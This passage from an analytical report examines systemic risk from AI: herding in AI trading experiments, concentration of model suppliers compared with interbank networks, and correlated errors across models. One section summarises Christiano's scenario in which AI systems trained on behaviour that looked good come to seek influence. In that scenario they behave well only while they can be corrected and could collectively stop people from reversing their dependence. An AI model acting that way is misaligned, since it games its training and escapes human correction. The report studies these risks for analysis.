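| Followed the hint | 51% | 97% | 19% |
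| Traded the same way whatever the hint | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Of which herding | about 6% | 0% | 47% |

In the remaining decisions, the traders followed only one of the two kinds of hint, stayed out of the market, or made an outright error.

Without the extra instructions, the agents avoided herding mainly because they failed to learn from other traders. In one round, four traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. But this ignored the evidence from the earlier trades, which raised the asset's value to 96 after a good hint and 83 after a bad one, so the right choice was to buy either way. An agent that neglects what others know is unlikely to join a panic, but it may also miss a real warning.

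The agents in the last column had instructions to maximise profit, and their prompts also stated when, according to theory, following the crowd was the best choice. They still herded in only 47% of decisions, although herding was the best choice in 82%. But they won an average of 15 units of play money, about four times the other agents' average of 3.8. Firms would therefore have a motive to give similar instructions, though outside the laboratory nobody can reliably tell an agent when the crowd is right. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that λ isn't a fixed property of the technology, because whoever writes an agent's instructions can change it.

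They also see a sign that presentation can override content, which would make agents easier to persuade. When Hansen and Lee coloured the good hints red and the bad ones green, without changing the written probabilities, a quarter of decisions became outright errors, with agents buying on bad news and selling on good. All of these errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 performed about as well as before. This is weak evidence that AI agents in general are easy to mislead. It better illustrates a common shock, since every copy of one model made the same mistake. The average across the four models hid the fact that one had failed on every decision.

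The experiment's implications for actual markets are unclear. Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who discussed *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a conference, asked what would count as private information for an AI system when almost everything available to it is public. If thousands of agents read the same news, they could all trade the same way without any of them ignoring a private hint. Liu also noted that the human results date from before 2009, and wondered whether finance experts who help train the models had taught them not to herd. All four models are now well out of date.

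Other experiments have found more copying. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading, describes a test in which models repeated analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. In a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors, optimism spread from agent to agent and produced price bubbles. The survey covers no study that measured herding among AI agents trading real money.

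### A market full of AI traders

Ross and colleagues examined how similar different models are, then what happens when they trade together. They first gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the asset's price relative to its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They worked out how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response from its trades. They then measured how closely what remained of the trades matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

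More capable models acted more alike. A pair's average capability and whether one company had made both models together explained 47% or 58% of the differences in how alike pairs acted, depending on the measure of capability. Having the same maker made no clear difference. Pooling more models removed only about half of the variance in a single model's remainder, because the models shared the rest.

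The remainders are not necessarily mistakes, since a model may have a good reason to respond to something besides the gap. The 21 pairs also provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could greatly influence the result.

Ross and colleagues mixed copies of one model in a market with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and later dropped to 90. As the share of AI traders increased, the price followed the true value more closely. With only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value ranged from 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Contact through a market can therefore reduce harm, because if one agent's mistake pushes the price too high, the others can profit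 by pushing it down again.

That benefit disappeared when all the agents received the same misinformation. In every round, they saw eight pieces of commentary that valued the asset at 25–30% less than their own information indicated. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average gap grew to five to seven times its size with random traders alone. With neutral commentary, every trade by an AI agent had moved the price in the right direction. With the misinformation, the share of trades that did so was 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

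These agents all received the false belief from the same source, not from one another, so this was a common shock and the simulation doesn't give a value for any branching ratio. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured obedience. A human trader given the same instruction by an employer might have followed it too.

The experiments also don't establish that more capable models do more damage when they share misinformation. The link between capability and acting alike came from models that answered separately, and the misinformation test used only three models. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded in the wrong direction most often, but its market had the lowest volatility under misinformation relative to the neutral case. Each simulated market also contained copies of only one model, and a market of different models might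 have behaved better or worse.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) mixed different models in market experiments that used 15 models. The mixed markets behaved very differently from one another, sometimes with large swings, even without an outside shock. The most profitable agents could also make the swings larger, so a firm that tested agents only on profit might choose one that made the market less stable.

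### Christiano's cascade

Damage done by some AI systems could lead to a much larger failure if it created conditions that others couldn't handle. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a society that has handed much of its work to AI. Some of the systems have come to seek influence, because training rewarded behaviour that looked good and behaving well served them. People notice small failures and fix them, which also prevents medium-sized ones. But eventually so much depends on AI that society could not recover if many systems failed together, an event Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure".

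A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then creates conditions unlike anything in the systems' training. A few systems go wrong and make conditions even stranger, so others go wrong too. People also panic and make mistakes. The systems that seek influence no longer have a reason to behave well, because nobody can correct them any more.

This is amplification, with a branching ratio above one, meaning that each failure causes more than one other on average. But the failures spread mainly through their effects on the outside world, not through messages or shared tools. Dividing agents into separate blocks would not stop the spread if all the blocks depended on the same power grid or financial markets.

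Christiano later explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might not be able to switch the systems off. The systems would be like 100 billion employees who do nearly all of the work, with no other workforce to fall back on, and they could collectively prevent anyone from reversing the change. A later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, added that companies may automate even the work of understanding a field well enough to put AI into it, so people might know little about the systems they depended on.

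Economists have long studied what happens when people delegate work to agents whose interests differ from their own. Such agents can keep some of the gains for themselves because nobody can check everything they do. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson read Christiano as predicting that these losses would grow as AI improved, until people were worse off than if they had never delegated anything. Hanson objected that the research gave little support for this. Christiano replied that the scenario doesn't require unusually large losses on each task. He worried that AI systems as a group would become a powerful competitor to humanity.

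The economic models rarely consider agents more intelligent than the people they work for, so they don't give much support to either side. Hanson's objection also concerns the growing power of AI systems, and it mostly doesn't apply to the cascade. Systems could fail one after another during a crisis without any of them seeking influence, if they depended on one another and coped badly with unfamiliar conditions. That part of the scenario is easier to believe than a permanent loss of control, which requires much more, including AI systems with enough physical or military power to stop people from regaining control.

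Christiano gave no probability for the scenario and, as with banks before 2007, a good record would be weak evidence against it.

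## How concentrated is dependence on a few models, compared with bank networks?

The damage a faulty model could do depends partly on how many companies use it. Economists have mapped the payments and loans between banks in detail, but figures for AI come mostly from surveys and analysts' estimates. Both networks have a few large hubs and many small members. However, a small bank's failure can hurt a large bank that lent to it, while a start-up's failure barely affects its model's provider.

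### Three banking networks

American banks send one another large, urgent payments through a system called Fedwire. In *The Topology of Interbank Payment Flows*, Soramäki, Bech and colleagues (2006) drew a separate network for each of 62 days in 2004, linking two banks if either paid the other that day. On the first day there were over 6,600 banks and 70,000 links. The links that carried 75% of the money joined only 66 banks, about 1% of the total, and 25 of those banks dealt heavily with one another.

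On an average day, the banks in the main part of the network used only 0.3% of the possible links between them. Almost half paid four other banks or fewer, while the most connected bank paid about 1,900. Even so, 95% of pairs were within three steps of each other, because so many routes ran through highly connected banks. The network looked quite different just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so data from ordinary days may be a poor guide to a crisis.

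Unlike a payment, a loan leaves the lender exposed until the borrower repays it. Craig and von Peter (2010), in *Interbank tiering and money center banks*, therefore mapped loans between German banks. They looked for the set of core banks that best fit an ideal pattern. In that pattern, core banks all lend to one another, each core bank borrows from and lends to banks outside the core, and the outer banks never lend to one another.

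In mid-2003 the best fit was a core of 45 banks out of 1,802. Two thirds of the possible links within the core existed, compared with 0.6% in the whole network. About 91% of the roughly 19,700 links involved a core bank. The other 1,723 links joined two outer banks and accounted for less than 2% of the total loan value.

The core was also very stable. A core bank had a 94% chance of still being in the core three months later, and the core stayed much the same when Craig and von Peter removed the two best-connected banks, which together had more links than the next fifteen. Craig and von Peter (2014) extended the data to 2012 in the published version and again found strong evidence of this structure. The 2010 map leaves out foreign lending and loans below a reporting threshold (€1.5 million for most banks).

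Austria's banks form an even clearer hierarchy. *The Network Topology of the Interbank Market*, by Boss, Elsinger and colleagues, covers about 900 banks in ten snapshots between 2000 and 2003. Many small agricultural banks dealt almost entirely with a head institution for their state, and the state institutions had a national one above them. Two banks that both dealt with a third had only a 12% chance of dealing with each other, and the average distance between banks was 2.3 steps. Boss and colleagues had to estimate about a tenth of the entries in their table of loans and didn't measure the size of a core.

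### The concentration index

The Herfindahl index, the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share. If four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Its inverse, 3.3, is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be equally concentrated.

The index also has a direct meaning for shared faults. Suppose each deployer uses one model, and each model independently has a probability p of a fault that affects all its deployers. Let sᵢ be the share of deployers that use model i, and let Bᵢ be 1 if that model has a fault and 0 otherwise. The share of deployers affected is the sum of sᵢBᵢ, and its variance is

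$$p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2$$

The sum on the right is the concentration index. On average, a share p of deployers is affected, however the market is divided among models, but the variance of the affected share is proportional to the index. Four models with the shares above therefore reduce the variance as much as 3.3 models with equal shares would, if their faults are independent.

Markets with the same index can have very different worst cases. A market with one supplier at 52% and eight at 6% each also has an index of 0.30, but a single fault there could affect 52% of deployers, compared with at most 40% in the first market. When the main concern is a catastrophe, the largest share is therefore a more useful first check than the index.

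Surveys often give only the combined share of the top three suppliers, which leaves the index very uncertain. If three suppliers together have 80% of a market, the index could range from 0.21, if those three are equal and everyone else is tiny, to 0.64, if one of them has nearly all of that 80%. These limits are equivalent to 4.7 and 1.6 equal-sized suppliers, respectively.

### How many suppliers does AI have?

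The Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the three largest outside model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms reported. For cloud suppliers, the figure was 73%. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) reports that the figure for models had been 18% in 2022.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the top three providers had 79% of cloud and computing relationships in the regulators' 2026 survey. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in use, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms considered highly material to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Dependence on outside suppliers seems to be growing most where a failure would matter most, although the group of firms that answered changed between surveys.

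In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite a much higher figure from another publication, which is that over 80% of deployments depend on three foundation model providers. The British figure of 44% is probably lower because it covers all kinds of AI. In 2024 only 17% of the uses firms reported involved foundation models, and the rest included older techniques, which many specialist suppliers offer. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, so the 44% figure may well be out of date.

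Rodríguez Fernández cites analysts' estimates for the layers beneath the models. Amazon has about 30% of the world's cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 13%, while Nvidia makes about 92% of the graphics processors in data centres. The table converts all these shares into an equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, and gives a range where the figures aren't enough to calculate the index exactly.

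| Layer | Reported share | Equal-sized suppliers | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Top three: over 80% of deployments | At most 4.7 | How much each deployment does |
| AI models, UK finance, 2024 | Top three: 44% | 5.2 to 15.5 | Suppliers that build on someone else's model |
| Cloud and computing, UK finance, 2026 | Top three: 79% | 1.6 to 4.8 | The size of each contract |
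| Cloud, worldwide, 2025 | 30%, 21% and 13% | 5.1 to 6.6 | Whether customers use it for AI |
| Data-centre graphics processors, 2025 | Nvidia: 92% | 1.2 | AI chips of other kinds, such as Google's own |

Chips are the most concentrated layer, but probably the least important one for alignment failures. A chip shortage or defect would mostly cause delays and outages. Hardware can still affect a model's output, as when a compiler bug on one type of chip corrupted Claude's answers, but a model's goals and tendencies come from its training. The table's figures for models therefore matter most for misbehaviour, but they are also the least certain.

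### Market share and reach

Market share can understate how many companies a fault would affect, because many companies use several models. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used DeepSeek's. These figures add up to 183%, so firms used about two of the four providers on average, and at least 33% must have used both OpenAI and Google.

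A fault in all of OpenAI's models could reach 76% of the firms. For comparison, the largest supplier in Leytes's artificial network served 88% of the banks. OpenAI's share of the supplier relationships is smaller, at 76/183, or 42%, if each counts equally. The index for the four suppliers is 0.31, equivalent to 3.2 suppliers of equal size, which makes the market look moderately divided despite OpenAI's reach.

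Reach also overstates the danger because a firm counts as a user whether it runs its fraud checks on a model or has one team that drafts emails with it. In addition, each provider offers several models, and a fault in one may not be in the others. The best measure would be the share of important decisions that depend on each version of each model, but no survey described here collects that.

### Families of open models

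These counts mostly leave out companies that download a model and adapt it, but many of those companies publish the results on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models there and traced family trees from each base model to its descendants. The trees varied enormously in size. Models in the same family tended to resemble one another, but two models adapted from the same parent were usually more alike than a parent and its offspring.

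That is surprising because it means people who adapt a model tend to change it in the same direction. It fits the worry that companies could independently introduce the same fault by fine-tuning in similar ways. But it is only weak evidence, since the resemblance was in things like licences, languages and written descriptions, which doesn't show whether the models make the same mistakes.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) tracked 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from 2020 to 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their share of downloads, first to independent developers and community groups and later to Chinese companies, especially DeepSeek and Alibaba. Intermediaries also emerged that compress or adapt base models for others to use. If most people get a popular model from one intermediary, that intermediary's own mistakes can spread too.

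Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a bank might download a model once and run it for millions of customers, while an automated test might download the same model every night and never serve anyone. The family trees depend on people declaring which model they started from, and they leave out models that companies adapt but don't release.

### Hubs inside the network and hubs above it

A core bank in Germany lends to smaller banks and borrows from them, so losses can pass through it in both directions. A simple calculation shows what these two-way links do. Suppose that each failed core bank brings down c other core banks and a outer banks on average, that each failed outer bank brings down b core banks, and that outer banks don't affect one another directly. The failed outer banks in any round are those brought down by the core banks that failed in the round before, so the number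 of core failures Cₜ in round t follows

$$C_{t+1} = c\,C_t + ab\,C_{t-1}$$

If failures grow by a factor R each round, then R² = cR + ab. With invented values of c = 0.5, a = 4 and b = 0.1, R is 0.93 and the failures die out. If b doubles to 0.2, R rises to 1.18 and the failures spread. The change comes entirely from losses that small banks pass up to core banks, since core banks are no more likely than before to make each other fail.

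In AI supply, influence runs mostly from models to deployers. A faulty model can harm thousands of deployers, but a deployer that misuses the model or goes bankrupt does little to the model. When c and b are both zero, the branching ratio R is zero however large a is. Failures then stop after one step, but that step might reach a thousand companies. The branching ratio is the number to watch in a bank network, but here it would understate the risk.

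Distance also matters less for deployers of a hosted model than for banks. On the Fedwire map, the average bank is 2.6 steps from another, and at each step in a lending network, somebody's capital may absorb the loss. Every deployer of a hosted model is one step from the model. Two deployers of the same model are two steps apart on a map, but a mistake by one doesn't spread through the model to the other.

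Density, the share of possible links in use, also affects the two kinds of network differently. An extra lender can share a bank's loss, but an extra model gives a deployer another possible source of faults unless the deployer uses it to check or replace the first one.

The size of the largest hub therefore matters more in AI supply. On an average day in the Fedwire data, the busiest bank paid about 38% of the other banks in the main network. When New York Fed economists modelled a cyberattack on one of the five most active American banks, it affected an average of 38% of the payment network, including knock-on effects, according to MBA Newslink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk*. The two figures match by coincidence. OpenAI's reach of 76% is twice as high, even without knock-on effects, though using a model is a much looser criterion than being harmed by a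 missing payment.

### Where influence runs upwards or sideways

A model family with several generations has hubs at more than one level. A fault in the original base model could appear in every branch, while a fault introduced by an intermediary would affect only its version and the models built on it. Faults are also less likely to reach more distant descendants, because each round of further training may remove them. With a hypothetical 70% chance of surviving each round, a fault would survive three rounds in about a third of cases. The experiment on planted bias suggests that some faults are much harder to remove.

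Deployers can also influence later models. ChatGPT users' ratings helped make GPT‑4o sycophantic, and text that AI products publish online can end up in other developers' training data. When a model serves very many products, a fault can keep spreading even if very few of them pass it on to other models. Suppose a faulty model affects 1,000 products and one in 500 passes the fault to another widely used model. Each faulty model would then lead to two more on average. The spread would take months or years because it requires new training, and it would soon stop because there are so few large models to affect.

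Resellers and software companies make the market look more varied than it is. If ten suppliers of customer-service software each have 10% of the market, the index is 0.10, the lowest possible with ten suppliers. But if six of them use the same base model and the other four each have their own, the index for base models is 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 suppliers of equal size. A company that bought from two of the ten at random would have a one in three chance of getting the shared model twice.

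Some of the largest suppliers depend on one another, much as core banks do. Cloud companies sell computing power to AI developers, invest in them and resell their models. Microsoft, for example, has a $13 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Rodríguez Fernández. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

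This is the part of AI supply that most resembles a bank network, and a clearing model like Eisenberg and Noe's could be applied to it almost unchanged. But these debts would spread bankruptcy, and neither bankruptcy nor its consequences would make a model misbehave. For example, a developer that ran out of money might shut down its service, and its customers might all move to a rival, which would make that rival a larger hub.

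### Do the results on bank stability carry over?

Researchers have often found that networks with a few large hubs withstand random failures well, because most members are small and a random failure usually hits one of them. Soramäki and colleagues cite studies that found such networks vulnerable to attacks aimed at the hubs. Boss and colleagues, however, thought the Austrian bank network's structure suggested stability even against deliberate attack.

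The first finding only partly carries over. In the market with one supplier at 52% and eight at 6%, a fault in a randomly chosen supplier would affect 11% of deployers on average, and eight times out of nine it would affect only 6%. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage would choose the largest supplier, affecting 52%.

Those studies also tested whether the surviving members could still reach one another. That test suits payments, which need a route from one bank to another, and to some extent it suits outages. It is the wrong test for misbehaviour, because better connections let misbehaviour do more harm, and a hub that keeps working while its model gives bad advice would still pass.

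Strong core banks can protect a banking system by absorbing a small bank's default. A model can't protect deployers from one another in this way, because their losses don't reach it. Money helps a developer test its models and repair them faster, but it doesn't keep a fault from reaching deployers the way a bank's capital can keep a loss from reaching other banks.

Craig and von Peter could predict which banks were in the core from ordinary balance-sheet data, mainly because core banks were large. A supervisor without data on loans between banks could therefore still make a good guess at which banks were hubs. Size is a less reliable guide for model developers, since a small company can publish an open model that thousands of others adapt, and resellers hide some of the dependence on large developers. The hubs also change faster in AI. Germany's core kept nearly all its members from one quarter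 to the next, whereas the leading sources of open models changed substantially within a few years.

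## How correlated are the failures of AI models?

Two AI models that each get a tenth of their answers wrong could fail on the same questions or on entirely different ones. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much models' mistakes overlap, mostly by giving many models the same test, and have found far more overlap than chance would produce. They disagree about how much of it comes from the models rather than the tests. Almost none of the evidence concerns misaligned behaviour.

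### Four ways to measure shared failure

The simplest measure is the correlation of errors. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of questions that two models get wrong, and p₁₂ the share that both get wrong. The correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The correlation between two models' failures is 0 if they fail together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 questions. If both are wrong on 12, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5.

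This doesn't account for which wrong answers the models chose, so some researchers measure how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. If the models in the example picked the same wrong option on 8 of the 12 questions that both got wrong, that rate is 67%, compared with 33% for models that choose among the three wrong options at random.

Overall agreement is a poor guide, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond what accuracy predicts:

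$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

c_obs is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options. In the example, the models agree on 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones out of 100 questions, so c_obs is 0.80. Since c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, κ is 0.42. If the models had picked different wrong options on all 12 questions they both got wrong, κ would be 0.19. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

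The size of a shared failure depends mainly on whether both models fail, not on whether they fail in the same way. But identical failures are harder to catch, because a second model that repeats a mistake seems to confirm it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes failing on the same question from giving the same wrong answer. In the example, at least one model is wrong on 28 questions. Both are wrong on 43% of those, and they give the same wrong answer on 67% of the questions that both get wrong. Comparing the models' answers would therefore fail to reveal a mistake on 29% of the 28 questions (43% × 67%).

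The last measure, the effective number of independent models, converts a correlation into something easier to picture. Ross and colleagues' formula gives the variance of the average of N correlated outcomes. Setting it equal to σ²/n, the variance for n independent ones, gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 deployments and a correlation of 0.1 between their failures, the effective number of independent deployments is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. If each deployment fails 1% of the time, even a correlation of 0.1 means that when one fails, any other has an 11% chance of failing too.

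| Correlation | 10 deployments are worth | 1,000 deployments are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The effective number of deployments never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives the exact variance of the average error only if all the errors have the same variance. The formula also describes averages, not extremes, so an effective number of 10 doesn't mean that deployments fail in ten separate groups, and it doesn't limit how many can fail at once.

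### What the tests have found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

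They then estimated what made some pairs agree more than others. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and having the same architecture (the model's basic design) added 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more on the Hugging Face data and 13.5 points more on Helm. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points on Helm. Some pairs were alike for no known reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

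Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This probably overstates the models' shared error, because any quirk in the human ratings would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

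Goel and colleagues also found, in a study of 130 models, that the mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Overlap rose more steeply with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for this tuning.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as an answer key overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed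 since.

A deployer of a popular model may care more about how often copies of one model fail together than about how often different models do. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on questions that offered a true answer and a false one, often a popular misconception. Separate runs of one model had an average error correlation of 0.68, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Models from four different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2. In a simulated betting market, agents that all used the same Llama model were right about 66–70% of the time, whether there were five of them or forty. A single agent was right 70% of the time.

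Copies of one model don't always agree, because models choose their words partly at random. The correlation between copies of Llama rose to 0.85 with less randomness than usual and fell to 0.54 with more. Begin and colleagues also examined preference optimisation, a common kind of training that uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. It raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-weight model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-weight version. They conclude that such training causes monoculture, but they compared only copies of the same model. Their experiment therefore shows that the training makes a model more consistent with itself, not that it makes different companies' models more alike.

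Failures can be even more correlated when agents do longer tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents using the same model attempted the same missions and failed 39.4% and 37.2% of them. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.92. Pairs that never saw each other's work showed the same pattern, so mistakes passing between them can't explain it. The correlation was weaker, but still present, when the agents used models from different companies.

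Adding more models to a panel of AI judges can improve it very little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine judges from seven model families, and the panel did not clearly beat its best member on any dataset. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product information for online shops. The average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. That panel still outperformed each individual judge, so extra models can help even when their judgments are correlated.

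### Do people pick up the models' mistakes?

People who rely on AI for advice could repeat its mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT‑4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. By the effective-number formula, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

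Some answers may have been in the models' training data, since the questions had closed between 2019 and 2025. So Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with great confidence. The average correlation barely changed, rising from 0.77 to 0.78. This check would miss questions whose answers had leaked to only one or two of the models. Such leaks would tend to make the models' errors less alike.

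Measuring errors in this way has a more serious problem, because all forecasters face the same outcome. Two people who always answer 50% are both 50 points too low when the answer is yes and 50 points too high when it is no, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even if they made their forecasts independently. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research, but that range may come from different kinds of question. The models' forecasts are probably alike, but the correlation of 0.77 is an unreliable measure of how much they share beyond the effect of facing the same outcomes.

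Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced Metaculus users, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The users' forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the right answers. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than any of the models, so they had less reason than most people to defer to AI.

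Some of the influence may run the other way, from people to models. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users were most prone to overestimate the chance of a yes on largely the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The resemblance disappeared after the release, but five subjects are too few to tell whether that was due to chance.

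### Is it the models or the questions?

Models with nothing in common can still fail on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy, with a 5% chance that any model gets one wrong, and half are hard, with a 55% chance. Every model then gets 30% wrong overall. Two models whose errors are independent on each question would both fail on (0.05² + 0.55²)/2, or about 15% of questions, compared with 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% if every question were equally hard. The correlation between their errors would be about 0.3, entirely because the questions vary in difficulty.

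Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined whether this could explain the earlier findings. (Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.) They returned to the same two leaderboards with a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives every model j an ability θⱼ and every item i an easiness dᵢ, and predicts that

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

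where Φ turns a score into a probability, as in Vasicek's model of bank loans, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predictions from the models' actual results and measured the correlation of what was left.

When the analysis treated every question as equally difficult, models appeared strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When it let difficulty vary, most of that correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On this evidence, much of the correlation that Kim, Goel and their colleagues measured could arise simply because some questions are harder than others.

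Jo and colleagues got the opposite result in another experiment, where they kept the version with varying easiness but changed which models they included. They found almost no correlation when they included only OpenAI's models, although these models presumably share designs and training data. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as they added other companies' models. The same happened with 40 closely related programs for predicting people's incomes, which looked independent until the analysis included programs of other kinds.

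The analysis has to infer how hard a question is from the models' own answers. If only OpenAI models are tested and they all get a question wrong, the question looks hard. If other companies' models are included and get it right, the failure looks like a weakness that OpenAI's models share. Comparing the leading models with one another would therefore not reveal a blind spot that they all had.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a rich enough baseline can explain away any correlation at all. Suppose there are several types of question, with a share hₖ of type k, and pₖⱼ is the chance that model j gets that type right. If the models are independent within each type, the chance of a particular pattern of results y, where yⱼ is 1 if model j is right and 0 if it is wrong, is

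$$P(y)=\sum_k h_k\prod_j p_{kj}^{\,y_j}(1-p_{kj})^{1-y_j}$$

Jo and colleagues proved that, whatever the pattern of joint failures, questions can always be divided into types within which the models' failures are uncorrelated. With m models there are 2ᵐ possible combinations of right and wrong answers, so one type for each combination is enough. A question's type then determines exactly which models get it right, which leaves no correlation within any type. A baseline built from these types fits the data perfectly but doesn't explain why models fail together. They also proved that the leftover correlation shrinks to zero as a baseline gets closer to fitting the data perfectly.

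There is no single answer to how much more correlated models are than they should be. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, what the baseline may explain, and then to try several baselines and account for any differences. When they modelled two kinds of ability instead of one, the models on Hugging Face fell into groups that matched their developers better than the subjects they were good at. They took this as evidence of some real monoculture on Hugging Face, but could not tell whether the same was true of Helm.

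Other evidence suggests that the questions are only part of the explanation. When Goel and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty, similarity was about the same at every level, rising slightly for the hardest. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing the text. If two models' answers compress into less space together than apart, they have patterns in common. Pairs with fewer common patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, but hard questions can't easily explain it, since every pair faced the same questions. The result shows that some pairs have more in common than others, but it doesn't measure how much all the models share.

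Estimates of correlation also depend on which joint failures researchers count. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gives more weight to failures on easy tasks, since two models that both fail where most succeed are more likely to share a weakness. Near-unanimous agreement on a wrong answer can also result from a flawed test question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

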